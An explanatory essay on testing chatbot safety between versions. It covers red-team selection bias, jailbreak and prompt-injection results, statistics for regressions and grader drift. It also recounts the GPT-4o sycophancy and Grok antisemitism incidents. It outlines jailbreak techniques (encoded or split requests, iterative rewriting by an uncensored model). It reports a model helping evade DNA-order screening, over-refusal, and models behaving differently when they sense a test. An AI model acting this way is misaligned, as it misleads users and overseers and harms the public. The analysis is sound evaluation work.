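Suppose an old and a new model each fall for 1,000 of 10,000 possible attacks. If their weaknesses are unrelated, only about 100 attacks work on both. When a tester collects the 1,000 attacks that beat the old model and runs them on the new one, the new model refuses about 90% of them and the old model refuses none, even though the two are equally robust. If the tester had started from the attacks that beat the new model, the old one would have looked better by the same margin.

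Real models share many weaknesses, which makes the effect smaller. If half of those 1,000 attacks worked on both models, the new one would refuse 50%, which would still look like a large improvement when there was none.

OpenAI says that the older models' low scores are expected for this reason, and that they don't represent performance on real traffic. Keeping an attacker out of training, as OpenAI did, guards against a model that has memorised particular tricks, but it doesn't remove the problem, because the prompts in both halves were still aimed at older models.

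The same caution applies to OpenAI's tests of ordinary conversations. After its earlier tests became too easy, the company introduced harder examples from real use, built around cases its existing models handled badly. A new model with different weaknesses would tend to score better on these examples even if it made just as many mistakes overall.

Comparing models that the attackers did not target avoids most of this bias. OpenAI later ran the fixed prompts on two smaller models of the same generation, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Sol refused 81.3% of the severe biology prompts and Luna refused 73.0%, compared with 98.2% for Astra. Since the attackers had aimed at older models, the selection gave none of the three an obvious advantage, and the gap is more likely to reflect a real difference in robustness. However, OpenAI warns that some of Luna's higher scores may come from a tendency to refuse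 too much, including legitimate requests, rather than from robustness.

A better remedy is to generate new attacks for each model. In OpenAI's second kind of test, attacking software converses with the model over several turns and adapts its approach to the model's answers. OpenAI plots the results against the number of attempts the attacker is allowed, and the model succeeds only if it withholds unsafe help in every attempt. Astra did better than earlier models against these attackers, which OpenAI had kept out of training and describes as quite different from those it trained against.

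This is stronger evidence than the fixed prompts because the attackers could look for Astra's own weaknesses. But the attackers came out of OpenAI's earlier red-teaming exercises, so they too may be best at finding the kinds of weakness that older models had.

The third kind of test covers **prompt injection**, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the system will read, such as a web page or an email. OpenAI retired two older tests because recent models had nearly perfect scores on them. On the automated replacement, the defence against planted instructions succeeded 99.79% of the time, up from 96.23%. The success rate reached 99.99% on a related test, in which users try to override a developer's instructions. Because these scores are also nearly perfect, the replacement tests are close to being retired too.

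Gray Swan, an outside tester, used 1,810 attacks from contests held up to April 2026. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, a reduction of about two thirds. In OpenAI's own test of planted instructions, failures fell by about 94%. The drop may be larger in OpenAI's test partly because OpenAI uses GPT-Red both to train its models and to test them for prompt injection. The two tests also used different attacks and numbers of attempts, so comparing their results can't establish how much of the gap is due to GPT-Red.

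### Overfitting to known attacks

A critic could say that stored suites lead developers to patch the specific cases in them. The parcel company's engineers, for example, could eliminate failures on the 30 stored variants by blocking 30 phrases, which would make the chatbot hardly any safer.

There is good evidence that a system can resist familiar attacks almost completely and still fail against an attacker who adapts. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, with 7,826 harmful requests. Franco counted an apparent success only if at least four of a panel of five models judged it harmful. Six fixed disguises, such as encoding the request or splitting it into pieces, worked in 0.17% of nearly 47,000 attempts on Opus and 0.04% on Fable.

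In another attack, an uncensored model wrote several versions of each request, read the replies and developed the most promising versions. This succeeded on 8.5% of requests against Opus and 5.0% against Fable. Both models would have had excellent results on a test suite built from the fixed disguises.

But training a model on known attacks can also help it resist attacks left out of the training. In each round of the system that Zheng and colleagues built, three automated methods attack the current model, and the software uses the successful attacks to train the next one. They tested the result with X-Teaming, an attack that adapts over several turns, which they had left out of the training. Its average success rate across four models fell from 86.01% to 31.45%. Against GPT-5.6 Luna, the best existing model in their comparison, it succeeded 56.69% of the time.

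So the training protected the models against much more than the attacks it used, but almost a third of the new attacks still succeeded. X-Teaming is also a known method that researchers could choose to hold out, so it is easier to prepare for than a technique nobody has invented yet.

Held-out attacks also become less reliable as a test when a team reuses them to choose fixes. Suppose the parcel company's engineers try 20 fixes, each with a true failure rate of 15%, and test each one with 200 replies to the same 10 held-out variants. Even if every reply were independent, the best of the 20 would on average show a failure rate of about 10% by luck. The engineers would choose that fix and believe they had made progress, even if they had never read a held-out case. Once a result has guided a fix, the team should move those cases into the open suite and write new ones.

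Fresh rounds of red teaming solve this problem but make versions harder to compare, since a round may find more failures only because its attackers were better. To keep versions comparable, a team can use the same attacking software, harmful requests and budget each time, while letting the software write new prompts for each model. The team can then run a stronger attacker separately, preferably against both the old and new versions.

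Franco's study shows why the attacking model has to stay the same from one test to the next. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, Franco tested it with two of the original methods, which succeeded 8.19% of the time, compared with 2.72% against Fable 5. Most of the rise came from a single persuasive rewording of each request, whose success rate went from 0.42% to 7.63%. Fable 5.1 may well be weaker against persuasion, but Franco had also switched to a newer attacking model, and the experiment can't separate the two causes.

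A stored suite is still useful because people who want to misuse a system will try published attacks first, since these require no new work, and because a later update can bring old faults back. A developer may reasonably stop publishing results for a test that every recent version has passed, as OpenAI did with its two prompt-injection tests, but should keep running the test.

SecureBio, an independent organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, received early access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026. One of its benchmarks asks a model to help get dangerous DNA orders past suppliers' checks. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), earlier pre-release models had refused every request even with their biological filters off, while GPT-6.2 Astra refused 2.1%. Sometimes it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept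 helping, but its advice could still have worked for the dangerous one.

SecureBio reported this four days after getting access. A week later it received updated versions from OpenAI, and the new model refused 100% of the same requests with the filters off. The versions with full production safeguards had refused them all throughout, so a test of the complete system would have found nothing wrong. But the 100% refusal rate has the same weakness as the parcel company's 2%. OpenAI knew which behaviour had failed, and a perfect score on the same benchmark doesn't show how the model would respond if someone asked for the same help in a different way.

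Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found both new models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, and that it adjusted what they would refuse in high-risk areas. After such an adjustment, a developer also has to rerun the harmless requests to check for over-refusal.

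## When does a worse score mean a worse model?

Suppose version 7 of the parcel chatbot fails 20 of 1,000 safety prompts and version 8 fails 32. The failure rate has risen from 2.0% to 3.2%, and somebody must decide whether to hold back the release. The update may have made the chatbot worse. But a chatbot's replies vary, so version 8 may have had an unlucky run, or the grader may have become stricter between the two tests. Statistics can help rule out bad luck but not a stricter grader, and with a large enough sample, the grader's change will look like a highly significant fault in the chatbot.

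### Counting the prompts that changed

Both versions answered the same 1,000 prompts, so the company can line up the results:

| | Version 8 passes | Version 8 fails |
|---|---|---|
| Version 7 passes | 962 | 18 |
| Version 7 fails | 6 | 14 |

The two versions get the same result on 976 prompts, so only the other 24 are evidence of which is better. The new version fails 18 prompts that the old version passed, and passes 6 that the old version failed.

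If the update made no difference to the overall failure rate, a prompt whose result changed would be as likely to be newly broken as newly fixed. Each of the 24 would then be like the toss of a fair coin. With B newly broken and F newly fixed prompts, and n = B + F, the chance of at least B newly broken ones is

P = Σ C(n, k) / 2ⁿ, summed from k = B to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k prompts out of n. For 18 out of 24, this comes to 190,051 / 16,777,216, or 0.011. Doubling it, to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction, gives a two-sided **p-value** of about 0.02. A fair coin would produce a split this uneven about once in 44 attempts.

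This is the exact form of McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947. His original version used an approximation, (B − F)² / (B + F), which is less reliable when few results have changed.

A common mistake is to compare the two failure rates as if each version had answered its own random set of prompts. The calculation is then

z = (0.032 − 0.020) / √(2 × 0.026 × 0.974 / 1,000) = 1.69,

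which gives a p-value of about 0.09. By the usual 5% convention, the company would dismiss a rise that the paired test counts as significant. The unpaired calculation allows for the possibility that version 8 happened to get harder prompts, which can't have happened here.

The two failure rates don't contain enough information for the paired test. All three rows below describe a rise from 20 failures to 32:

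| Newly broken | Newly fixed | Exact two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 0.0005 |
| 18 | 6 | 0.02 |
| 32 | 20 | 0.13 |

A developer who publishes only the two rates therefore leaves readers unable to tell strong evidence from weak.

The test also needs at least six changed prompts to reach significance at the 5% level. Five newly broken prompts and no newly fixed ones give a two-sided p-value of 0.06. The three private-data cases that broke in the earlier comparison of 300 cases give a p-value of 0.25, so the company would learn far more from the repeat runs than from this test.

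Even a small p-value is reliable only if the coin tosses are independent. If the 18 newly broken prompts are all paraphrases of one request, the company has found only one problem. A p-value of 0.02 also doesn't mean that there is a 2% chance that the update is harmless. That chance depends on how plausible a regression was before the test, which differs between a one-line edit to the prompt and a new model. The size of the effect matters too. Here the best estimate is a rise of 1.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 2.2.

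### How much results vary when nothing has changed

A change in 24 results out of 1,000 isn't alarming in itself. In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues at Amazon (2026) found a similar rate after making changes that in theory shouldn't affect a model's answers. They ran Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 25,282 test questions with the temperature at zero. They then ran the same command again, switched to different serving software, used one processor instead of eight, and moved to older hardware. Each time, between 1.3% and 2.8% of the answers switched between right and wrong. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so doing the same sums in a different order can give slightly different results, and even a tiny difference can change which word the model picks.

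The team then tested compressed versions of several models. They used a one-sided form of McNemar's test, because they only wanted to detect losses. This halves the p-value for a drop, but it is legitimate only if the tester decides on it before seeing the results. Some of their comparisons with the original models were:

| Model and change | Answers that switched | Change in accuracy, points | One-sided p-value, all tasks pooled |
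|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, same command again | 1.3% | +0.02 | 0.63 |
| Llama 8B, older hardware | 2.7% | +0.14 | 0.92 |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit model | 8.7% | +0.04 | 0.60 |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit attention and cache | 9.0% | −0.79 | 0.00002 |
| Llama 8B, 4-bit weights | 12.6% | −1.73 | below 0.00001 |
| Llama 70B, 8-bit attention and cache | 4.2% | −0.29 | 0.025 |

The third and fourth rows have almost the same number of switched answers, but only the fourth shows a loss. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* treated a switch in 5% of answers as a warning sign. That rule would have flagged both rows and missed the loss in the 70B model. The change in accuracy depends on how unevenly the switches divide between answers that got better and answers that got worse. A company may still care about the 8.7%, since improvements elsewhere don't help customers who relied on the answers that got worse.

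Pairing let the team detect much smaller changes. The **standard error** is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. With pairing, the standard error of the 0.79-point drop was 0.19 points, so the drop was about four standard errors. If the team had treated the two runs as independent, the standard error would have been about 0.44 points, and the drop would have been less than two standard errors.

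Kübler and colleagues say their method can confidently attribute even a drop of 0.3% to real degradation, but their result for the 70B model supports this less strongly than their other results do. They applied three tests to each model and counted a loss as significant if any of the three gave a p-value below 5%. The p-values for the 70B model were 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076. None of these would remain significant after a strict correction for running three tests, whereas the result for the 0.79-point drop easily would.

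### Asking each prompt more than once

Because replies vary, the company may want ten replies to each of its 1,000 prompts. That gives it 10,000 results, but not 10,000 independent ones, since ten replies to the same prompt have the prompt's difficulty in common. If N is the number of prompts and k the number of replies to each, then

variance of the estimated failure rate = (A + W / k) / N.

A measures how much the true failure rate differs between prompts, and W measures how much replies to the same prompt vary. Sampling more replies per prompt reduces only the uncertainty that W adds to the score.

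Suppose the chatbot fails half the time on 4% of prompts and never on the rest, for an average failure rate of 2%. Then the variance between prompts (A) is 0.0096 and the average variance within a prompt (W) is 0.01. With 1,000 prompts and one reply to each, the standard error is 0.44 percentage points. With ten replies per prompt it is 0.33, and more replies could not bring it below 0.31. An analyst who treated the 10,000 replies as independent would calculate 0.14, understating the standard error by more than half.

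The floor of 0.31 applies to claims about prompts in general. If the company only wants to know whether version 8 does worse on these 1,000 prompts, the differences between prompts no longer matter. Ten replies to each prompt would then bring the standard error for one version down to 0.1.

To compare two versions when each prompt has several replies, the company can calculate each prompt's failure rate under both versions and take the difference. It then randomly swaps the labels "version 7" and "version 8" within each prompt, thousands of times, and counts how often the average difference is at least as large as the real one. This is a permutation test, which Kübler and colleagues also use for scores that aren't simply right or wrong. On pass-or-fail results, their permutation test gave almost exactly the same p-values as their version of McNemar's test.

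### What "no significant difference" leaves open

**Statistical power** is the chance that a test will detect a change of a given size if the change is real. Let δ be the true rise in the failure rate and c the share of prompts whose results change. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, an approximation that Kübler and colleagues derive becomes

power ≈ Φ(δ√(N / c) − 1.96),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Turned round, it gives the number of prompts needed for 80% power, which is about 7.85 × c / δ². If 2.4% of results change, as in the chatbot example:

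| True rise in failure rate | Prompts needed for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 1.2 points | about 1,300 |
| 0.5 points | about 7,500 |
| 0.2 points | about 47,000 |

With only 1,000 prompts, the company would miss a real rise of half a point more than four times in five.

Since only changed results count, Kübler and colleagues recommend removing questions that are unlikely to change. They ran the original 8B model ten times, with some randomness, on a test of 12,032 questions. On 5,604 of them it was always right or always wrong. Dropping those nearly halved the computation needed for each later comparison and kept 86% of the changes caused by 4-bit compression.

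This is good advice for someone who tests dozens of compressed copies of one model, but it would be risky for a safety suite. A new failure would be most surprising on a prompt that the old chatbot never failed, and the discarded questions still contained 14% of the changes. The company could run the shorter suite after every edit and the full one before a release.

A test with low power will often miss a real change, and its result is easily mistaken for evidence that the model is no worse. Suppose another update breaks 10 prompts and fixes 8. The p-value is 0.81, so the difference is not significant. But the 95% interval runs from a fall of 0.6 percentage points to a rise of 1.0, and for a chatbot that failed 2% of the time, a rise of 1.0 would mean 50% more failures. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) uses "comparable" to mean that an exact McNemar test found no significant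 difference, and it applies the word to a rise in the failure rate on hateful content from 9.6% to 17.3%.

Calling an update no worse requires a margin set in advance, as did the earlier claim about insults. With a margin of half a point, the update that broke 10 prompts and fixed 8 would fail, because its interval extends to 1.0. The test hasn't shown whether the chatbot got worse, so the company needs more prompts.

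Perfect scores need the same careful interpretation. By the rule of three, a model that passes all 300 independent prompts could still have a failure rate as high as about 1 in 100 (more exactly 0.99%, the value of p at which (1 − p)³⁰⁰ is 5%). To lower that limit to 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

Two perfect scores in a row are even weaker evidence about whether anything has changed. Suppose an update raises the true failure rate tenfold, from 0.05% to 0.5%. The old version has an 86% chance of passing all 300 prompts, and the new one still has a 22% chance. About one time in five, both will pass every prompt and the comparison will not show the increase.

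### Testing many categories at once

Developers usually report several categories of harm, and each extra test is another chance of a false alarm. If an update changes nothing and the company tests 20 independent categories at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

When a team tests a harmless update on 20 categories at the 5% significance level, on average one category will show a "significant" regression by chance. A team that reports the worst category's p-value without mentioning the other 19 will therefore find "significant" regressions in most harmless updates.

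The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each of the 20 categories is then tested at the 0.25% level, and the overall chance of a false alarm returns to about 5%. The correction also lowers the power of each test. A category with no newly fixed prompts would need ten newly broken ones to count, instead of six, and the p-value of 0.02 in the chatbot example would no longer be significant.

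Bonferroni may be too strict for safety tests, because missing a real regression is usually worse than investigating a false one. A company can instead test each category at the 5% level, rerun any flagged category with fresh prompts, and block the release only if the second test is significant too. A harmless update has a 0.25% chance of failing both tests in any one category, the same as under Bonferroni, and the second test can be much larger because it covers only one or two categories. The company should set this rule beforehand, because if engineers can rerun a failed test until it passes, a bad update will eventually get through.

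Kübler and colleagues compare three ways to reach a single verdict from several benchmarks. The first pools all the newly broken and newly fixed cases, and works best when an update does a little damage everywhere. The second takes the benchmark with the most striking drop and simulates how striking the worst drop in the set would be by chance. It works best when the damage is in one place. The third, Fisher's method, combines the separate p-values, and its performance falls between the other two.

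In one result, storing the 8B model's weights in 8 bits lowered overall accuracy by only 0.11 points, with a pooled p-value of 0.21. The test for the single worst drop gave a p-value of 0.014. Safety teams should pay attention to tests for the worst drop, because an update that makes a chatbot worse only at handling self-harm is still a bad update.

### When the measuring tool changes

The 4-bit version of the 70B model scored 18% where the original scored 57%. The p-value for this drop was among the smallest in that study, and chance can't explain it. But when the team checked the compressed model in different serving software, the loss was much smaller, and they concluded that the first program probably had a bug. Most of the drop seems to have come from that software, so anyone who trusted the p-value would have been misled about how much compression harmed the model.

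A changed grader is harder to notice, because nothing crashes and every score looks plausible. The best-documented case comes from toxicity research. When Jigsaw retrained Perspective API, users couldn't stay on the old version. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues measured the effect in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) by sending old texts back to the service.

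The paper starts with the prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, which Gehman and colleagues had scored before September 2020. By February 2023, Perspective's labels for about 10,000 of them had changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 had changed the other way, although the text of the prompts was the same. The paper reports a net fall of 49% in the number of toxic prompts, but the counts in its own table, 21,744 and 11,676, give 46%.

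Many of the new scores were clearly better. The opening "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" scored 0.84 in 2020 and now scored 0.11. An unfinished sentence about developing an internet-connected product went from 0.78 to 0.02. Some obscene insults that the old version had missed now scored high. Jigsaw hadn't damaged its classifier, but even a real improvement makes new scores incomparable with old ones.

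Pozzobon and colleagues then rescored the stored outputs of the 37 models in Stanford's HELM benchmark, which had been running for about six months. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 went from 10.7% to 9.0% and rose from 35th place to 23rd. One Microsoft model dropped two places even though its score stayed at 9.6%. The least toxic models stayed near the top, so the old ranking was still good enough to identify the best models, but not to order those in the middle, where scores were close.

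The changes also distorted research on making models less toxic. When the team rescored the same outputs from UDDIA, a method published only months earlier, its expected maximum toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. A researcher who compared a new method's 2023 score with UDDIA's published figure would therefore have overstated the new method's advantage by nearly ten points. No single conversion factor can correct such comparisons, because the retraining changed scores more for some methods than for others.

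Updating only half of a test causes another kind of error. Studies often report results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts. When the team rescored the models' continuations but kept the 2020 labels for the prompts, the models looked less toxic than when the team rescored both. One likely reason is that the "toxic" group still contained harmless prompts like the one about arthropods, which rarely lead a model to produce offensive text.

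Hartmann and colleagues accept that Jigsaw had good reason to retrain, since slurs and coded language change. They object that Jigsaw retrained without version numbers or a record of changes, and announced updates only in a mailing group that it said couldn't cover every update.

After Perspective closes at the end of 2026, nobody will be able to repeat even Pozzobon and colleagues' exercise. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* rules out direct help with moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers can still compare a new classifier with Perspective on those texts, but the archive has no scores for replies that chatbots write after the closure.

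Language-model graders have the same weakness. A hosted grader may change while keeping a name such as "latest", and any edit to the policy in a guard model's prompt also changes the test. Hartmann and colleagues observe that people track versions of such prompts no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked versions of its models.

### Scores from different reports

Developers also change their tests on purpose, and some warn readers about it. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on that family of models, notes that the company had recently updated its automated text-safety tests to cover more, so the results aren't comparable with those in earlier reports. Google also keeps updating the prompts for its assurance evaluations, the separate tests that inform release decisions. It says this can make strict comparisons between model families difficult, and so describes the trend in words.

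Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) reports an automated text-safety violation rate 8.7 percentage points higher for Gemini 2.5 Flash than for Gemini 2.0 Flash, with both models scored on the same updated test. Google gives reasons to doubt that this was a serious regression. Gemini 2.0 had refused many harmless requests, and the company had trained its successor to answer more of them. People who read the replies flagged by the automated grader found that they were overwhelmingly false alarms or "not egregious", mostly in creative writing. The two models also showed similar safety in the separate release tests.

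This is better evidence than the automated score alone, but it doesn't cancel the 8.7 points, because violations that aren't egregious still count. Reviewers who read only flagged replies also can't find the harmful ones that the grader missed. False alarms explain a rise only if the grader makes more of them for the new model than for the old one, so reviewers need to read the old model's flagged replies too. Google doesn't report how many of those its reviewers read, or how many of the flagged cases were false alarms and how many were mild violations.

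Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) repeats the warning that its results aren't comparable with earlier cards. It reports a rise of 0.10 points in text-safety violations over Gemini 3.0 Pro, but gives neither the number of prompts nor a confidence interval. Detecting a rise that small would take about 78,000 prompts by the power formula, if 1% of results changed between the two models. The reported rise may well be noise, and adding it to changes from earlier cards would be meaningless.

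Two OpenAI system cards show how much a model's score can change when the test changes. In the May 2026 card, GPT-5.5 Instant passed 82.7% of the prompts on hateful content and GPT-5.3 Instant passed 90.4%. In a card from August, both models scored 100%. On images related to self-harm, the newer model's score fell from 98.2% to 86.8% and the older model's fell from 99.3% to 87.1%. Two models are unlikely to both improve in one category and both get worse in another, so the test itself had almost certainly changed. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets evolve and that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable, but it doesn't say whether the policies, graders or datasets changed here.

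On the August test of hateful-content prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly worse than GPT-5.5 Instant. Anybody who compared the cards would wrongly see a large improvement, from 82.7% passed by GPT-5.5 Instant in May to 98.2% passed by GPT-5.6 Sol in August.

OpenAI handled another change in the same May card more usefully. It had found that longer answers tend to score higher on HealthBench, its test of health advice, so it began adjusting for length and recalculated older models' scores. GPT-5.5 Instant led GPT-5.1 Instant by 0.1 points before the adjustment and by 1.8 after it. Readers may dispute the adjustment, but OpenAI applied it to both models.

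### Separating the grader from the chatbot

The company can find out whether its grader has changed only if it has kept the old replies. It can then grade both versions' replies with both graders. Suppose the rise from 2.0% to 3.2% came from testing version 7 in June with one grader and version 8 in December with its replacement:

| | June grader | December grader |
|---|---|---|
| Version 7's stored replies | 2.0% | 3.1% |
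| Version 8's replies | 2.1% | 3.2% |

The update changes the score by 0.1 points in either column, and the new grader changes it by 1.1 points in either row. The original comparison changed both the model and the grader, so it added the two effects together. If the update's effect differed between the columns, the graders would be recognising different things, and somebody would have to read the replies they scored differently.

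More data would have made the diagonal comparison more misleading. The grader described earlier, which wrongly flagged 2% of harmless replies, marked 1,088 of 50,000 chatbot replies as harmful. If its replacement wrongly flags 3%, it would mark 1,587 of 50,000 similar replies. The difference is more than nine standard errors, even though the chatbot hasn't changed.

To make these comparisons possible, the company should store the grader's version, instructions and threshold with the replies, grades and configuration it already keeps for the baseline. A grader is easiest to keep fixed if the company holds its weights. If the grader is hosted, the company can request a dated version but depends on the supplier to keep it running. Hartmann and colleagues point to EleutherAI's widely used evaluation software as an example of good practice. Each of its tests has a version number. When a change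 would affect comparisons, contributors raise the number and note what they changed.

When the grader changes, the company should rescore old and new replies together and discard the old scores for that comparison. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that public benchmarks keep a control set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. If the control scores change, the benchmark's operators should rescore every model, and mark or remove any whose outputs they can't rescore.

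A control set can show that a grader has changed, but people need to label the texts to determine whether the change was an improvement. The labelled set has to be large, especially on the harmless side, where a small shift has a large effect. If two versions of a grader disagree on 2% of harmless replies, detecting a rise in false alarms from 2% to 3% takes about 1,600 labelled harmless replies. The company also needs enough harmful replies to detect a drop in the share the grader catches, and these are harder to collect.

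Human labels can also become outdated, because people's sense of what is offensive changes. The company can have new readers relabel part of the set each year without seeing the old labels. If the new readers disagree with the earlier readers more than the earlier readers disagreed with one another, the company's standard has probably changed, and the company should say so when it publishes the next score.

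A company that still relies on Perspective has until the end of December to score its stored replies with both Perspective and its replacement. After that, it can still rescore old replies with the new tool, but it can't check how the two tools differ on its own customers' conversations.

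## Why have harmful updates passed their tests?

Accurate tests can't stop a bad update if they don't cover the behaviour that got worse, or if nobody runs them. Two incidents from 2025 are documented well enough to trace step by step. In April, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered its users. In July, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages on the social network X during the roughly 16 hours that a faulty update was live.

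### GPT-4o, April 2025

**Sycophancy** means flattering or agreeing with users against their interest. In OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company admits that the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. It gives this sequence of events:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Before release | Offline tests and a small user trial look good. Some expert testers feel that the behaviour is slightly off. OpenAI decides to launch. |
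| Thursday 24 April | The rollout begins. |
| Friday 25 April | The rollout is complete. |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the model is not behaving as expected. Late that night it edits the system prompt to reduce the harm. |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours. |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes its full account. |

The fault arose in training. OpenAI has a model write replies, scores them with several reward signals (such as correctness, helpfulness and safety) and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The April update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

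An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose an honest reply to a bad business plan scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.3 and 0.9. Three engineers each propose a change that moves 20% of the total weight from the main signal to user approval. With any one of the changes, the honest reply scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.42. With all three, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.66 to 0.62, and training starts to favour flattery.

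OpenAI tested the combined model before launch, but none of its release tests tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, not flattery of people asking for advice. The user trial was misleading because people often like being agreed with, and a larger trial would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

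A sycophancy test needn't be expensive. Testers could write 500 flawed plans and present each one twice, once as the user's and once as a stranger's. If the new version is much kinder to the user's plans than the old version, it has become more sycophantic. Testing both versions would take 2,000 replies, plus staff time to write the plans and check the grader.

Even without hindsight, OpenAI had good reason to test for sycophancy. Its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for a while, its published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But none of that work had become part of the release process.

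The expert testers' warning is harder to judge. They hadn't identified sycophancy, which wasn't on their list of things to check, and some were more concerned about tone and style. Suppose one update in ten is harmful, and testers feel uneasy about 60% of harmful updates and 20% of harmless ones. An update that made them uneasy would then have a 25% chance of being harmful, up from 10%. That is too low to justify cancelling a launch, but high enough to justify delaying it a few days to find out what is bothering them. OpenAI launched because the trial users were positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

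OpenAI promised several changes afterwards:

- It would add sycophancy tests to the release process and treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even on qualitative evidence and even when user trials look good.
- It would give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes add an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers try an update and comment on it directly.
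- It would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. It hadn't announced the April one in advance because it expected the effect to be small.

The commitment to act on qualitative evidence matters most, because a sycophancy test detects only sycophancy. The alpha phase should produce more informative feedback than thumbs-up ratings, but people who volunteer to test software may not be those who ask a chatbot for personal advice.

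### Grok, July 2025

Grok replies publicly on X when users mention it in a post. Late on 11 July xAI apologised for its behaviour and published a technical explanation, which *groks instructies*, a page on a Dutch website, reproduces at length. Together with NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), it gives the following timeline, in Pacific time:

| Date | Event |
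|---|---|
| Friday 4 July | Musk announces that xAI has improved Grok "significantly". |
| That weekend | xAI adds a line to Grok's system prompt telling it not to shy away from well-substantiated but politically incorrect claims. |
| Monday 7 July, about 11 pm | A change to code upstream of the bot adds a set of old instructions to its prompt. |
| Tuesday 8 July, morning | xAI notices the posts and starts to investigate. |
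| Tuesday 8 July, about 3:13 pm | xAI disables Grok on X. The same day, it removes the line added at the weekend. |

By then Grok had called itself "MechaHitler", attached antisemitic stereotypes to a user's surname and named Hitler as the person best suited to deal with Jewish people.

xAI blamed three of the eleven old instructions. One told Grok to be blunt and not to worry about offending people who were politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and a third to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. xAI's engineers identified these lines through ablations, which means removing parts of a system to see which ones matter. In a thread full of hateful posts, the instructions led the bot to match the hatred instead of refusing. Other services that used the same model were unaffected, which supports xAI's claim that the fault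 lay outside the model.

Journalists initially had a different explanation. NPR reported that the behaviour appeared to stem from the line added at the weekend, and Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, also noted that the posts followed that change. The timing somewhat favours xAI's explanation, because the worst posts came on Tuesday, hours after the code change and about two days after the prompt edit. But xAI didn't mention the weekend line, so outsiders can't tell whether the old instructions would have done as much damage without it. In both explanations, the change was to the text the model read rather than to the model itself.

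Musk's explanation that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" accounts for only part of its behavior, since Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported that some of the Nazi references appeared without any prompting.

xAI did have tests that might have caught this. When it has a new model, it first tests the model alone, then connects it to the bot for end-to-end tests and red teaming, using the kinds of people who post on X. The July change involved no new model, and xAI doesn't say whether anyone ran these tests on it. Rerunning 500 stored threads, some of them hateful, after every change to the surrounding code would cost very little for a service of this size.

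Another check takes even less computation because it doesn't run a model. The software can assemble the prompt for a few sample posts and compare its fixed parts with the approved text. This check would have found eleven extra instructions before anyone saw a reply. It wouldn't have shown that they were harmful, and it would have accepted the weekend line, which xAI had added deliberately.

Here too the risk was known beforehand. In May 2025 Grok had denied the Holocaust and repeatedly brought up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and then published the prompt. Publishing it helps outsiders only if it contains all the instructions given to the model, and in July it apparently did not.

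After the July incident, xAI deleted the old instructions and simulated the posts and threads that had triggered the offensive replies, to confirm that the fix worked. It also said it had added monitoring and new pre-release checks, but it did not describe them.

### Models that recognise a test

Running every test on the whole system still assumes that the model behaves the same way when it isn't being tested. **Test awareness**, also called evaluation awareness, is a model's recognition that it is being tested. The model may state this in its written reasoning, or researchers may find signs of it only in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing a reply. Neither OpenAI nor xAI blamed test awareness for the 2025 incidents, but it could make good results misleading even for a team that avoided both companies' mistakes.

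There is experimental evidence that a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) located a pattern in the activations of several open models that tracked this awareness. Strengthening or weakening the pattern significantly changed the models' safety behaviour, and the effect differed between models.

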